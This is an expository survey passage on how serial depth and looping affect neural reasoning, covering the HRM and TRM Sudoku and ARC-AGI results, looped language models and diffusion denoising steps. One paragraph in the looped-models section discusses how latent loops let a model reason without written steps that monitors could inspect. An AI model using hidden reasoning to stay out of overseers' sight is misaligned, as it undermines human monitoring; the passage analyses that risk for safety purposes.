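Values between 0 and 1 can guide a search better than true and false can. In formula H, for example, the number of false clauses gives a search almost no direction when each variable must be either true or false. If a, b and c are instead the probabilities that the three variables are true, the expected number of false clauses is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). This is 7/8 when all three probabilities are 1/2, and it falls when any of them moves towards zero. Following the slope downwards therefore leads directly to the solution, in which all three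 variables are false.

Large random formulas are harder, because they have many assignments that satisfy almost every clause but are far from any solution. QuerySAT solved more of these formulas than NeuroSAT, but simulated annealing solved more than either. Simulated annealing needs no training and uses random changes to reduce the number of false clauses.

Energy-based inference is also a loop. In each iteration, the system computes the slope of the energy by running its network forwards and then backwards, which takes a fixed number of layers. If the number of iterations is fixed too, the whole computation has constant depth.

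### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that fixed depth confines a standard transformer to AC0 or TC0. They describe their own model, HRM, as computationally universal "when given sufficient memory and time constraints", meaning it could simulate any Turing machine.

HRM has 27 million weights and consists of two four-layer transformers. In each cycle, one transformer updates its vectors twice and the other updates its vectors once. Two cycles make up a segment, after which the model proposes an answer. A learned rule then determines whether the model stops or runs another segment, up to a fixed maximum.

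Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, notes that HRM uses the stopping rule only during training. In the tests it always ran all 16 segments. Each segment runs a four-layer network six times, so the model has an effective depth of 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers.

The claim to go beyond TC0 fails if the number of steps has a fixed maximum. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that repeating a block r times multiplies the depth of its circuit by r, so the depth stays constant when r is fixed. HRM as tested is in effect a 384-layer transformer whose layers share weights. It also spends the same time on every puzzle of a given size, so it is an example of fixed-time inference. Only a version with unlimited steps and memory could be universal.

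A limit on the number of loops may not matter in practice, since Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer can compose a million permutations in 20 loops.

The extra depth helped HRM with Sudoku. Wang and colleagues used puzzles that required a conventional solver to backtrack 22 times on average. After training on 3.8 million examples, an ordinary eight-layer transformer solved 16.9 per cent of the test puzzles, and HRM solved nearly all of them. Making the ordinary transformer deeper improved its results, but making it wider did not. A version of HRM trained with at most 8 segments also did better when it could run 16 during testing.

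More loops help only while the vectors keep changing. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM tends to settle in the first stable state it reaches, which may represent a wrong solution.

### A smaller network with better training

Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two transformers with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM stores its current answer in one set of vectors and its intermediate work in another. The network updates the intermediate vectors six times and then the answer once, and it runs this cycle three times per segment. Each segment therefore applies 42 layers, and 16 segments apply 672. The table shows results on hard Sudoku puzzles after training on only 1,000 examples.

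| Model | Layers per segment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 24 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 42 | 87.4% |
| TRM with fewer repetitions | 12 | 73.7% |
| TRM with training signals only through the last updates | 42 | 56.5% |

Depth accounts for part of TRM's success, since cutting it from 42 to 12 layers per segment lowered the score by 14 points. The training method mattered more. The version in the last row was trained like HRM, with corrections computed from only the last updates in a segment. It scored 31 points lower than the full model, despite having the same depth, and also scored lower than the model with 12 layers per segment.

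### What drove the ARC score

HRM became famous mainly for its result on ARC-AGI-1. In each task of this test, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3 per cent on public tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured 32 per cent on hidden tasks and then investigated the cause of the model's success in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

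The two-speed design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about five points of HRM. The repeated segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

But most of that benefit came from training. ARC Prize took a model that had been trained with up to 16 segments and ran it with only one at test time. It scored over 15 points higher than a model that had been trained with one. Serial steps at test time can't explain that difference, because both models used the same number.

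Much of the score also came from training on the test tasks, using their example pairs but not the answers. A model trained on these examples alone reached 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when it also trained on other tasks. HRM identifies each task by a learned label, so it can't attempt a task it wasn't trained on. This looks more like amortised search than longer reasoning about a new problem.

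TRM raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 to about 45 per cent and won ARC Prize's first-place paper award for 2025. It also works in parallel, solving many altered copies of each task, for example with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, and taking a vote among the answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that this accounts for a substantial part of the score.

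### Looped language models

*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that also have loops built in. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, repeats a block of four layers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, it scored 58.5 per cent with 8 loops, 64.7 with 16 and 65.2 with 32. Going from 16 to 32 loops nearly halved its speed. The small gain isn't surprising, because HellaSwag questions don't obviously require long chains of steps.

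Kohli and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, using questions that take several lookups in sequence. They trained a four-layer block, looped eight times, on questions that needed up to 12 lookups. When they ran more loops during testing, the model could answer some questions that needed more than 12.

Loops don't fully replace separate layers. In a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, a model that ran 12 layers twice averaged 34.3 per cent on mathematical word problems, while a model with 24 different layers averaged 29.3. But the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text, possibly because it had half as many layers and so fewer weights in which to store facts. A loop does give the model a second chance to use the facts it has. If an early layer stores the name of element 86 and a later layer stores the fact that Tesla died at 86, the model can retrieve his age in the first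 loop and the element in the second.

A learned stopping rule doesn't always save time. The language model Ouro has one, but Le and colleagues report that its released code still runs every loop, then returns the answer from the loop the rule chose. The rule therefore doesn't change how much computation a question gets.

Loops also make a model harder to monitor. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning in hidden vectors leaves no written steps to inspect. Korbak and colleagues argued for monitoring on the grounds that long serial tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. The more loops a model can run per token, the longer a task has to be before the model needs to write.

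### Denoising steps

Liu and colleagues propose that on many important problems, more parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires more serial steps. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and they assume that NC ≠ P, so some problems in P are inherently serial. One of their examples is Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. It has only eight simple rules, but if NC ≠ P, there is no general way to predict a distant row much faster than computing the rows in between.

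They also count mathematical questions as inherently serial because solving them resembles evaluating a circuit. This is less certain, since the steps of many school problems can be combined in pairs. As practical evidence, they cite an experiment on controlling a simulated human body, in which a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096.

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and run a network many times, one after another, removing a little of the noise each time. Liu and colleagues prove that if a single run of the network is in TC0, then any problem the model solves with high probability is also in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. The proof builds on an earlier result that the error after T steps is at most proportional to d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output. If d doesn't grow with the length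 of the question, a fixed number of steps is accurate enough at every length, and a fixed number of constant-depth runs still has constant depth.

The first denoising step shows why the later ones add so little. It starts from pure noise, which contains no information about the answer. The network learns to predict the average of the possible clean outputs, and if a question has only one correct answer, that average is the answer. A perfectly trained network would therefore have to solve such a problem in its first run.

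The theorem applies only if the network has learned the standard denoising task well, which a shallow network can't do for a problem outside TC0. In principle, a network trained badly or for another purpose could use its steps to pass on intermediate results, as a looped transformer does. The theorem also requires the size of the output to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a diffusion model that fills in a long text, which could include intermediate steps. Like other depth limits, the theorem concerns only the worst case.

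Liu and colleagues point out that diffusion models gain little from extra steps in practice. Image quality levels off at around 300 steps, and a language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. These results fit the theorem, but they measure average quality on tasks that may not need long chains of steps. A direct test would check whether more denoising steps let the model predict more distant rows in a problem such as Rule 110.
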